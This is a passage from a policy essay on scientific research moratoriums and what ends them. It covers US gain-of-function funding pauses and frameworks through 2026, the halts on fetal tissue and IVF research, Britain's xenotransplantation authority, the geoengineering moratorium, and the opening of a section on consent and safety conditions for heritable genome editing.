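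Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible". He pointed out that no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that the broad discussion officials had promised, modelled on Asilomar, had not happened. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board who directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but worried that other people might now repeat their experiments in worse laboratories. He thought there were still unexplored ways to share the details only with those who needed them.

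### The 2014 funding pause

In 2013, the United States adopted rules that included a framework for deciding whether to fund research that might make H5N1 spread between mammals through droplets. About twenty months later, in October 2014, the government paused new funding for such research.

A series of accidents in federal laboratories followed. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had passed on anthrax bacteria that staff wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of workers. In July, forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture.

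None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country. That made assurances like Kawaoka's less convincing. In 2013 he had defended the restart by saying that researchers understood the risk and took every precaution.

On 17 October 2014 the government paused funding for certain projects on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, two severe respiratory diseases. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily.

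The usual early figure for the number of affected projects was 18, but Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had initially halted 21 and that NIH had since exempted 10 of them. NIH probably revised its list as it examined individual grants. On either count, the pause affected a very small part of American virology, and on Collins's count, nearly half of the halted projects resumed before the new policy existed.

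People still argue about whether the pause stopped everything it should have. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH funded gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology throughout the pause. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the pause's definition. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists considered the project in mid-2016 and let it proceed. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group with a strong view on the matter, and its account of the committee's reasoning is open to challenge. Still, the episode shows a weakness in the pause's wording, because whether the pause applied depended on what an experiment could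 "reasonably" be expected to produce, and the agency funding the experiment made that prediction.

### From a risk study to a framework

The pause lasted thirty-eight months, though the government had planned on nine. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists the main steps. The biosecurity board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and a separate paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two symposia. The board completed its advice in June 2016. The White House issued guidance to departments in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned it into a framework that December.

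The risk assessment was roughly what *Nature* had asked for in 2013. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote it, mostly compared the risks of enhanced viruses with those of natural ones, because the data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes were too poor to support reliable absolute estimates. The biosecurity board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. It recommended that officials review that subset before funding it and refuse to fund some of it.

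This advice led to the main choice in the January 2017 guidance, to concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The White House also announced that a department could lift the pause once it had adopted a review process that followed the guidance. The department did not have to test the process first.

HHS published its framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH ended the pause the same day. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, welcomed much of the framework but said he would have liked to see whether it was working as intended before the moratorium ended. That would have been reasonable, and officials could have done it by reviewing a few proposals while the pause continued. Inglesby also suggested that funding agencies publish their experiences with the framework.

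### One proposal under the 2017 framework

Suppose a virologist applies to NIH for money to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals, and the work might produce a version that spreads more easily.

A panel of outside scientists first scores the application on its merits. If panel members notice that the work may create an enhanced virus of the relevant kind, an NIH officer records this in an administrative note and tells the panel not to let it affect their scores. NIH staff then check every application the agency is considering for funding and decide whether the framework applies.

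The framework applies only if the research is likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This means that the altered virus must probably be both highly transmissible, with a capacity for uncontrollable spread among people, and highly virulent, meaning likely to cause serious illness and death. If NIH staff think the bird flu virus would be only one of these, the application goes through the ordinary process. If they think it would be both, it goes to a group of experts at HHS, who apply eight criteria:

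- independent experts have found the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits justify the risks;
- no safer method would answer the question equally well;
- the researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident;
- they will communicate the results responsibly;
- the type of funding allows officials to manage the risks as the work proceeds;
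- the research is ethically justifiable.

The HHS group then makes a recommendation, and NIH decides whether to fund the project and on what terms.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for stricter controls for years, thought the fourth criterion, which required that no safer alternative exist, ruled out almost nothing. If a virologist asks whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, the dangerous experiment is the only way to find out with certainty, so the applicant would always pass. Lipsitch argued that the question itself may not be worth asking, because every strain in nature is different. By letting applicants define the question, the framework also let them determine whether a safer alternative existed.

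Osterholm objected that the criterion on communication did not settle which findings researchers should publish openly and which they should share only with people who needed them. Inglesby wanted to know how the reviewers would weigh risks against benefits, and worried about an exemption for disease surveillance, a purpose that does not make an enhanced virus any safer.

### How few projects it reviewed

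On the day the pause ended, Kawaoka said his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. His laboratory and Fouchier's were the first to receive approval under the framework, and the public learned of the approvals from press reports in early 2019.

Britschgi writes that the HHS panel "only ever reviewed a handful of experiments" and let almost all of them proceed unmodified. Sources usually put the number reviewed by the early 2020s at three.

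A small number of reviews was partly what the biosecurity board had expected, since it had said that only a small subset of research needed them. But the number would also have been small if NIH staff were failing to refer projects. The panel could not tell which was happening, because it only saw the projects that NIH sent it. Britschgi says, for example, that NIH never referred the Wuhan coronavirus work. An outside audit of the applications that NIH had decided not to refer would have been better evidence than the number of reviews, whatever it found.

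The COVID-19 pandemic also exposed a problem in the definition of which pathogens required review. Covid kills a small proportion of the people it infects, yet it killed millions because it spread so widely. A similar virus might not count as "highly virulent", so an experiment that produced it might escape review. In 2022 the biosecurity board drafted proposals to cover pathogens with lower fatality rates, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). Lipsitch told them the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

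### The policy that never took over

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains that the policy merged the 2017 framework with the rules on dual-use research and sorted the work into two categories, the higher one for enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Some biosecurity experts welcomed the policy, according to a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary of a *New York Times* opinion piece. They thought no country had clearer rules for this kind of science, and they asked Congress to extend the rules to research without federal money.

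The policy reached some privately funded research indirectly. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that institutions receiving any federal money for the life sciences were supposed to apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists. But funding agencies still had the final say on which experiments needed the stricter review.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to replace it. According to an NIH memo (2026), the order superseded the agency's implementation of the policy. Britschgi instead dates the policy's suspension to January 2025. Either way, no one could find out whether the policy worked.

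### The 2025 suspension

The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), the White House said the pause would last until officials had developed and implemented "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy". They had 120 days, until 2 September.

The condition resembles the one from 2014, except that the government now had to implement its policy as well as adopt it.

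The order also covered more research than the 2014 pause, which had named three groups of viruses. The 2025 definition applies to work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and changing which species it can infect. In *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), NIH announced that from 18 June it would end support for existing projects run by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in places with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force. NIH refused to consider exceptions, whereas the 2014 pause had let an agency head exempt urgent work.

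NIH gave its grant holders until 30 June to search their own projects for anything it had missed. Its own staff then disagreed about which projects met the definition. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had identified projects that might qualify and then improperly shortened the list. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

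In July NIH suspended about 40 projects, hardly any of which involved viruses. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The definition may have covered so many of these projects because tuberculosis already infects people worldwide and much research on it concerns drug resistance. The group also described a letter from Memoli that flagged 172 more awards for potential suspension.

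People on both sides thought the list was wrong. Ebright said that the officials responsible for virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting the dangerous projects in their portfolio, and that the list should have included dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. The shortened list is consistent with his accusation, but also with virologists at NIH believing in good faith that the definition excluded these projects. That month, scientists protested in a letter organised by ASM, the American microbiologists' society, that the suspensions were slowing work on treatments and diagnostic tests, and that the research already received close scrutiny.

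### A new policy, and projects still waiting

The September 2025 deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until he lost the post in August, said there was no practical reason for missing it. The arguments he had heard inside NIH were about how much of the review the public would see and whether agencies could bypass it on national security grounds.

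The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on 28 July. The policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also creates a category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a single, government-wide body has reviewed it.

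The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to change any part of the experiment that would make it qualify. The review body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared outside the rules, a check the 2017 framework lacked. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

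The suspension remained in place after the policy was published. Before it can end, agencies must issue guidance on how they will apply the policy, and the review body must exist. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the body. For the guidance, it gives a deadline of 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also reported that implementation was due in mid-November.

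In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused. By mid-November there was no public sign that NIH had issued its guidance or that the suspension had ended. By then, some of the projects had been on hold for about sixteen months, and a typical NIH grant lasts four or five years.

Many projects will not restart automatically when the suspension ends. NIH has said that it will then process those it flagged as "potential" cases under the new policy. Each will need a review to confirm that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and may need changes to its experiments. If the reviewers decide that a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, its researchers will permanently lose their federal funding. The experiments that the order was meant to stop will therefore go from a pause in federal funding to a ban on it.

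### Why the 2017 framework did not prevent another pause

The government met the condition it had set in 2014 by deliberating at length and adopting a policy. Eight years after adopting it, the government had paused the funding again and was replacing both that policy and its successor.

| Rules | Research covered | Who identifies a project | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 framework | H5N1 that might spread between mammals through droplets | The funding agency | HHS |
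| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | NIH staff | A panel at HHS |
| 2024 policy | Two categories of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | Researchers and institutions, then the funding agency | HHS, for the higher category |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, judged by seven outcomes | Researchers and institutions, with audits | One body for the whole government |

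Part of the explanation is that the 2014 pause could end once a policy was in place, whether or not critics accepted it. Ebright and Lipsitch had doubted for years that some of these experiments could ever be worth the risk. The framework gave officials a way to judge individual projects but did not resolve that disagreement. NIH's role added to the distrust, because the agency wanted the research done and also decided which projects its parent department would examine.

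The pandemic made the disagreement much more important politically. Many people came to believe the virus had escaped from the Wuhan laboratory. Its origin is still unsettled, but Britschgi notes that the health secretary and NIH director appointed in 2025 had both said gain-of-function research created the virus. Anyone who believes this will see the 2017 framework as a failure, however carefully officials followed it.

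All these rules were also executive branch decisions, so a new president could replace them without asking Congress. The 2017 restart was therefore easy to reverse, as is the 2026 ban. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new law. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, although declining may affect their eligibility for federal money later.

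### Were the rules too weak, or the pauses too costly?

The critics who think the rules were too weak have a good case about the review process. From 2013 to 2025, funding agencies decided which projects needed special review, and outsiders could not check the ones they left out. Britschgi reports that biosafety advocates would ideally like oversight outside the department that funds the research, which would need an act of Congress. The 2026 review body partly addresses the problem. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and agencies must send it researchers' declarations even when the researcher claims the rules do not apply. But the funding agencies set it up, and they still make the final decision after hearing its advice.

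Their case is weaker when they argue from the consequences. Ebright says this research could kill tens of millions of people and is just as dangerous in the United States as in China. This may be true of some experiments, but the 2016 risk assessment could not establish how likely such an accident was, and nobody has produced a reliable figure since.

Virologists answer that the research helps them recognise dangerous strains and choose drugs and vaccines before an outbreak, and that pauses do harm that safety advocates rarely consider. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, said that the 2014 pause left the future of his colleagues' work uncertain and that they spent time justifying it. He also said that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field. This makes the benefits lost to the pause about as hard to measure as the accidents avoided.

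The suspended tuberculosis projects are the clearest evidence of harm, since even people who wanted tighter control of viruses thought many of them posed little risk to the public. They also suggest that much of the harm came from how the research to be paused was defined, rather than from pausing itself. The 2014 pause stopped about 20 projects on named viruses and exempted many of them. The 2025 order was much vaguer in scope and allowed no exceptions, so it stopped research that few people had worried about and apparently missed much of the research that had raised concerns.

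The new policy requires reviewers to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to drugs and vaccines, but it does not specify whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the forbidden category. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought officials intended it to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. Allen Segal of ASM would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and better training. How strict the policy is in practice will depend largely on the guidance that agencies write and the first cases that the review body decides.

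## What happens when the required oversight body is late or never comes?

A late oversight body prolongs a pause, as happened with the overdue American virus policy, and one that never comes can turn the pause into a ban. After the American Ethics Advisory Board lapsed in 1980, federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) stayed blocked for thirteen years. But another American halt from the 1970s, also tied to a new body, ended almost on schedule.

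### A commission that reported

In 1973 the House of Representatives voted 354 to 9 to stop the federal health department from ever funding research on a living fetus outside the womb. The Senate wanted only a temporary halt. A committee of both chambers settled on the Senate's approach, according to *Research on the Fetus* (1975) by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects.

The National Research Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 93-348*, 1974) became law on 12 July 1974. Until a new commission had made its recommendations, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not conduct or fund research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, unless the purpose was to help that fetus survive. Exactly five of the commission's eleven members had to have experience of research on human subjects, so researchers could not outvote the rest.

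Congress gave the commission four months to make its recommendations, counted from the start of the month after all its members had taken office. The members were sworn in on 3 December 1974, so the deadline was 30 April 1975. The commission held seven meetings on the subject, heard 23 witnesses at a public hearing, and paid for a review of the scientific literature. It sent its recommendations to the health secretary on 21 May, three weeks late.

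The halt that Congress had ordered ended that day. However, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had added its own moratorium in August 1974 and kept it until new regulations took effect on 8 August 1975. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975) sets out the terms on which research could resume. For instance, a study that did not serve the health of a fetus in the womb could pose only minimal risk to it and had to seek important knowledge that researchers could not get another way. The secretary adopted most of the commission's advice but overruled it on one point to permit research on keeping very premature fetuses alive.

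The whole process took almost thirteen months. The deadline probably helped, although Congress set no penalty for missing it, and the halt would have continued indefinitely if the commission had never reported. The deadline was also counted only from the day the last member took office. The secretary had until 10 September to appoint the members, and they were sworn in nearly three months after that. A secretary who disliked fetal research could have made this delay much longer.

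In this case, unlike the IVF one, the commission had to act only once. After it reported, the research no longer depended on whether the commission still existed.

### How a review requirement became a ban

The regulations that ended the fetal research halt also covered IVF, on which the commission had made no recommendation. The department regulated this research very lightly. It added only one special requirement, which most commenters on the draft endorsed. An Ethical Advisory Board had to review each proposal and give its opinion before the department could fund the work, but the secretary did not have to follow the board's advice.

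The requirement turned into a ban in five steps:

1. The 1975 regulations told the secretary to establish two boards, but set no date for doing so and named no substitute reviewer in case a board did not exist.
2. A board did eventually form, under the name Ethics Advisory Board. In May 1979 it published its general conclusions on IVF, the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), and found that such research could be ethically acceptable. But the regulations required a review of each proposal, so the general report could not replace one.
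3. The department disbanded the board in 1980 and left the requirement in force. From then on, no new proposal could satisfy it.
4. For the next twelve years, no secretary either appointed a new board or repealed the requirement.
5. Congress cancelled the requirement in a law of 10 June 1993, as a later notice in the Federal Register (1998) confirms.

Before 1993, no one had to vote on whether the government should fund IVF research. Officials had no power to fund it whatever its quality, so they did not have to tell applicants that their work was wrong or badly designed. Applicants therefore had no reasoning on the merits to challenge.

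The regulations allowed the secretary to waive specific requirements if the benefits of a study were great enough, but only with the approval of the Ethical Advisory Board. Once the board was gone, the secretary could no longer grant these waivers.

It is hard to say how far this was deliberate. Hoke points out in *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* that the halt coincided with the presidencies of Ronald Reagan and George Bush, who both opposed abortion. Some of their supporters believed that an embryo has the same right to protection as a child. The 1979 board had taken a middle position, quoted by the National Academies, that an embryo is "entitled to profound respect" but not necessarily to the full rights of a person. However, the board lapsed in 1980, before Reagan took office, so his administration inherited the gap. A secretary could have closed it by appointing a board, but that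 would have been a public decision on a divisive subject, and leaving the posts empty attracted much less attention.

Removing the requirement did not by itself restart the research either. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that applications began to reach NIH in the summer of 1993. But NIH was uncomfortable funding the work without guidelines, so it asked a new panel which kinds of research were acceptable. Congress had removed the requirement without providing the ethical review it was meant to secure. In 1996, legislators replaced the ban that had come about by neglect with one they had voted for, when Congress began attaching to its annual spending laws a restriction on embryo research that Cook-Deegan calls a disguised ban.

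### An expert panel that the government overruled

Officials who appoint an oversight body on time may still not follow its advice. In the late 1980s, doctors hoped to treat Parkinson's disease and diabetes by transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses. On 22 March 1988, the US assistant secretary for health imposed what he called a temporary moratorium on federal funding for such transplants, and NIH convened a panel to advise on whether to continue them.

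The panel's 21 members included medical researchers, lawyers, ethicists and clergy, and they worked from September to December 1988. Childress's *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel* describes how a majority came to regard the use of this tissue as "acceptable public policy" if certain guidelines were in place. The vote was 19 to 2. According to NIH's *Report to Congress*, the committee that advises the NIH director endorsed the panel's report and recommended lifting the moratorium, NIH agreed, and the papers went to the assistant secretary in January 1989. Ten months later, the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium indefinitely.

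The administration's main worry was that some women might choose abortion because the tissue could help a patient. In *Fetal Tissue Research*, Scott identifies this as the central issue and quotes Bush's explanation for vetoing a bill that would have allowed the work: it was "inconsistent with our nation's deeply held beliefs". The panel had considered this worry, and its safeguards were meant to keep the research separate from the decision to have an abortion. Nobody could prove that the safeguards would work, because the moratorium prevented anyone from trying them in federally funded research.

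An essay from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, defends governments that rejected advice of this kind. Its author, who had testified for the Catholic bishops before several such panels, argues that the panels worked from moral premises that the administrations they advised did not share. He has a point, because the question was partly about the moral importance of abortion, and a committee of experts has no special authority to settle that for an elected government. But if no advice could have changed the decision, the moratorium did not really depend on the panel. Under the 1974 law, any report from the commission would have ended the halt, whereas it turned out that no report could end the 1988 moratorium.

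The pause ended for a political reason. On 22 January 1993, two days after he became president, Clinton directed the department to lift it in his *Memorandum on Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research* (1993). In March, NIH published interim guidelines based on the panel's 1988 recommendations, according to the Office for Human Research Protections' *Fetal Tissue Transplantation* (2003), so the material for safe rules had been available for more than four years. Researchers had been waiting too. Watanabe, in *With Five-Year Ban On Fetal Tissue Studies Lifted*, reports that they submitted proposals within days of Clinton's order.

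Congress then tried to prevent a repetition. The June 1993 law that cancelled the IVF requirement also explicitly authorized the health secretary to fund fetal tissue transplantation. It treated the panel's 1988 report as the report of an ethics advisory board (the provision is reprinted on CustomsMobile, a website of federal law), so officials could no longer hold up the research by asking for a new one.

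The same law changed the default for research in general. Once scientific reviewers had recommended a project, the secretary could refuse to fund it on ethical grounds only after convening an ethics board, and in most circumstances only if a majority of the board advised refusal. A missing board had blocked the research under the 1975 regulations, but the 1993 law let research proceed without one.

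Under the new default, much still depended on who chose the board's members. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Fetal Tissue Research* describes how in 2019 the government again required an ethics board to review new grants, this time for any work with human fetal tissue. The board met in 2020 and advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. In 2021 a new administration dropped the requirement.

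### Pig organs and an authority with little to approve

Oversight of animal-to-human transplants (xenotransplantation) went wrong in a different way in Britain, where the government created the oversight body quickly but closed it long before the technology was ready.

In the mid-1990s a Cambridge company, Imutran, was breeding genetically modified pigs and hoped to transplant their hearts into patients in 1996. An advisory group chaired by the lawyer Ian Kennedy concluded that using pig organs was acceptable in principle. But it thought human trials should wait, because scientists knew too little about how the organs would function, whether patients would reject them, and what infections they might carry. On 16 January 1997 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, accepted this advice and announced the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority. The Pharma Letter's *New xenotransplantation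 guidelines adopted in UK* described the result as an effective ban on human trials until the government appointed the authority.

David White, a co-founder of Imutran, was worried about the wait. He told Times Higher Education (*Hitch in pig organ trials*, 1997) that his company had facilities for trials in Britain "but no authority to apply to". Imutran planned to extend the work to the United States, where health officials had already published draft guidelines, though White said it was not doing so simply to avoid regulation.

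White soon had a body to apply to. The government named the authority's members on 14 March, two months after announcing the authority, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament. Application procedures followed in 1998. But setting up the authority met only part of the condition. The authority also had to assess whether researchers had filled the gaps in knowledge that the Kennedy group had identified, and advise ministers on each application.

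The authority received very few applications. By December 1999 only one had met its requirements, and the applicant then decided not to pursue it, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). Wright's *Book Review* (2006), which discusses a study of the field by Sheila McLean and Laura Williamson, reports four applications between 1998 and 2003. The authority approved none of them, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information.

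In the meantime, the health department commissioned three reviews for the authority, covering infection, physiology, and law and ethics. The authority's third annual report concluded that animal organs were unlikely to relieve the shortage of human ones soon. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with genetics and fertility, summarised the reasons: patients' immune systems still rejected the organs in the long term, and scientists had identified at least five more pig viruses of unknown importance. Hansard (2003) shows that by July 2003 Britain had approved no human trials and was not licensing relevant organ transplant research on animals. These reports suggest that scientific problems were a bigger obstacle than the authority, although its demands for information may have discouraged some applicants.

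The authority was meant to be temporary, hence the word "interim" in its name. Ministers had promised a law to regulate xenotransplantation "when parliamentary time allows" (Hansard, 1997). Parliament never passed one, so the authority worked without statutory powers for almost ten years. In December 2006 the health department disbanded it and issued guidance that left most decisions to ordinary research ethics committees.

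McLean and Williamson (2007), in *The demise of UKXIRA and the regulation of solid-organ xenotransplantation*, call disbanding the UK's xenotransplantation authority a mistake. They think a technique that raises such broad ethical problems needs a national body with overall responsibility. McLean was defending an authority she had served on, but the argument has some force. An infection from a pig organ could spread beyond the patient, and a local committee that sees one such application in a decade will not have the expertise to judge the danger. Still, it was difficult to justify keeping a specialist body that had approved nothing and had almost nothing left to review.

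The department replaced the review procedure when it disbanded the reviewer. The closure therefore at least avoided the American mistake with IVF, which was to leave in place a review requirement that nobody could meet.

### The American hold on pig tissue

The United States also stopped trials in 1997, but it did not need a new body to restart them. Earlier that year, researchers had found that a virus carried in pig DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory. Federal health agencies held a workshop on cross-species infection in July, according to the CDC's account of the American guidelines. In October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put trials with pig cells and tissue on hold. Companies had to develop tests to detect the virus in the pig material and in the patients who received it.

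This condition was narrow enough for a company to meet on its own, and the FDA already had the staff and legal power to decide when a company had met it. The agency could therefore let trials resume one at a time, and the first did so within months. But the hold dealt only with the virus and did not resolve the ethical questions the Kennedy group had also raised, such as the treatment of the pigs.

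Whole organs took much longer. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man a heart from a genetically modified pig under an FDA emergency authorisation, and he lived for two months. The agency cleared the first formal trial of pig kidneys in 2025, and surgeons in New York performed the trial's first transplant that year. Trials in 2026 are still small and test whether the organs are safe and how long they last. Britain had disbanded its specialist authority about nineteen years before the first of these trials began.

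### Geoengineering: a halt with no body assigned to end it

In the IVF and xenotransplantation cases, someone at least had the job of creating the oversight body. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with almost 200 members, called for a halt to climate geoengineering without giving anyone that job.

The decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* asks governments to prevent any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and someone has properly weighed the risks. It covers techniques that reflect sunlight or remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, but not the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere.

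An earlier phrase in the same sentence makes the halt apply in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". This could mean that the halt ends as soon as such mechanisms exist, or that adequate science and a proper look at the risks would be enough without them. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, thinks the decision requires both the mechanisms and the science, as well as no cross-border harm, a condition the paragraph does not state in those terms. The decision does not name anyone to choose between these readings.

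The text only "invites" governments to "consider" the guidance, so a country that ignores it breaks no obligation. The United States has also never joined the convention.

Small scientific studies are exempt if they take place in a controlled setting, are needed to gather specific data, and follow a thorough assessment of their environmental effects. They must also respect the convention's principle that countries should not damage the environment beyond their borders. "Controlled setting" could mean a laboratory or a carefully monitored patch of sea. The smallest outdoor experiments may not need the exemption. Germany's environment agency notes that the halt covers only activities that could affect biodiversity, which usually excludes such experiments (Umweltbundesamt, 2019).

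The parties had doubts from the start about who should build the missing mechanisms. In their 2010 decision, they commissioned a study of the gaps in regulation but warned that this convention might not be the best place to fill them. Two years later they acknowledged that the mechanisms were still lacking and that there was "no common understanding on where such mechanisms would be best placed". At least on one reading, the end of the halt depended on an institution that no party had undertaken to create.

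The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked one another for progress reports. The convention's secretariat wrote to governments in 2013 and again in 2015, and five countries replied: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. A later decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, acknowledged that very few parties had responded and that existing rules would be an incomplete basis for global regulation. In 2024 the parties reaffirmed the 2010 text again.

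Reaffirming the geoengineering halt is much easier than ending it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a change. ETC Group (2024) complains that at the 2024 negotiations Saudi Arabia alone forced the deletion of a paragraph that other countries had been willing to accept. A country that wanted the halt to continue could likewise stop the others from declaring its condition met.

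### The treaty amendment that has not taken effect

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, offered a more practical route. In October 2013 its parties adopted an amendment that would make rules for marine geoengineering binding. It would apply first to ocean fertilisation, adding nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Countries could issue permits only for legitimate scientific research, after assessing each project, and the parties could add other techniques later.

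The amendment would supply much of what the 2010 decision lacks, because national authorities would decide on individual projects under common rules. But it takes effect only after two-thirds of the protocol's parties have accepted it, and by 2025 only a handful of the more than fifty parties had done so. It also would not cover techniques that put particles into the atmosphere without placing anything in the sea.

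In 2023 the parties recommended that countries defer four other marine techniques, including making seawater more alkaline and brightening clouds over the ocean, except for legitimate research. This recommendation is not binding either. The amendment shows that governments can agree on a fairly detailed system of oversight and still fail to bring it into force, perhaps because few expect an application soon.

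### What has gone ahead

Nobody is known to have carried out geoengineering on a scale that would noticeably cool the planet. This is weak evidence that the 2010 decision has worked, because no country or company has been ready to do it. Smaller projects are a better test of the decision's influence.

The clearest conflict with the moratorium came in July 2012, when a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. The organisers wanted to increase salmon stocks and hoped to sell carbon credits. Canada is a party to the convention, and its government had not authorised the project. The incident added to the pressure for the London Protocol amendment.

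Scientists have mostly kept their experiments small and sought permission. Australian researchers have sprayed seawater into the air over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020 to test whether brighter clouds could protect the coral from heat. In August 2025 an American team released an alkaline solution into the Gulf of Maine to measure how much carbon dioxide the water would absorb. The team had a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Both groups wanted the kind of specific data the exemption describes, and both answered to national regulators.

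Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has no such scientific purpose. Since 2022 it has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. It began in Mexico, whose government responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. The company then continued in the United States, which is not a party to the convention. Its releases are commercial, so the research exemption would not cover them, but each one is probably too small to affect biodiversity. The 2010 decision gives no figure for how large releases must be, in one place or in total, before the halt applies.

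## Can public agreement or proof of safety be the condition?

Public agreement and proof of safety have both been used as conditions for lifting a moratorium, but neither has ended the halt in the field that relies on it most. Since 2015, scientists have asked for public agreement before anyone uses heritable genome editing, which makes changes to the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that later generations inherit. Since 2024, they have asked for proof of safety before anyone makes mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence sets both conditions.

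### A two-part test for editing embryos

By 2015 biologists could alter DNA in living cells far more accurately than before, mainly with a technique called CRISPR. That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. David Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, and Paul Berg sat on it. Both had signed the letter on recombinant DNA forty-one years earlier.

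The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use would also need proper regulation. Laboratory work on human embryos could continue, provided that nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. Treatments that edit other cells of the body could go ahead under existing rules, because patients do not pass those changes on.

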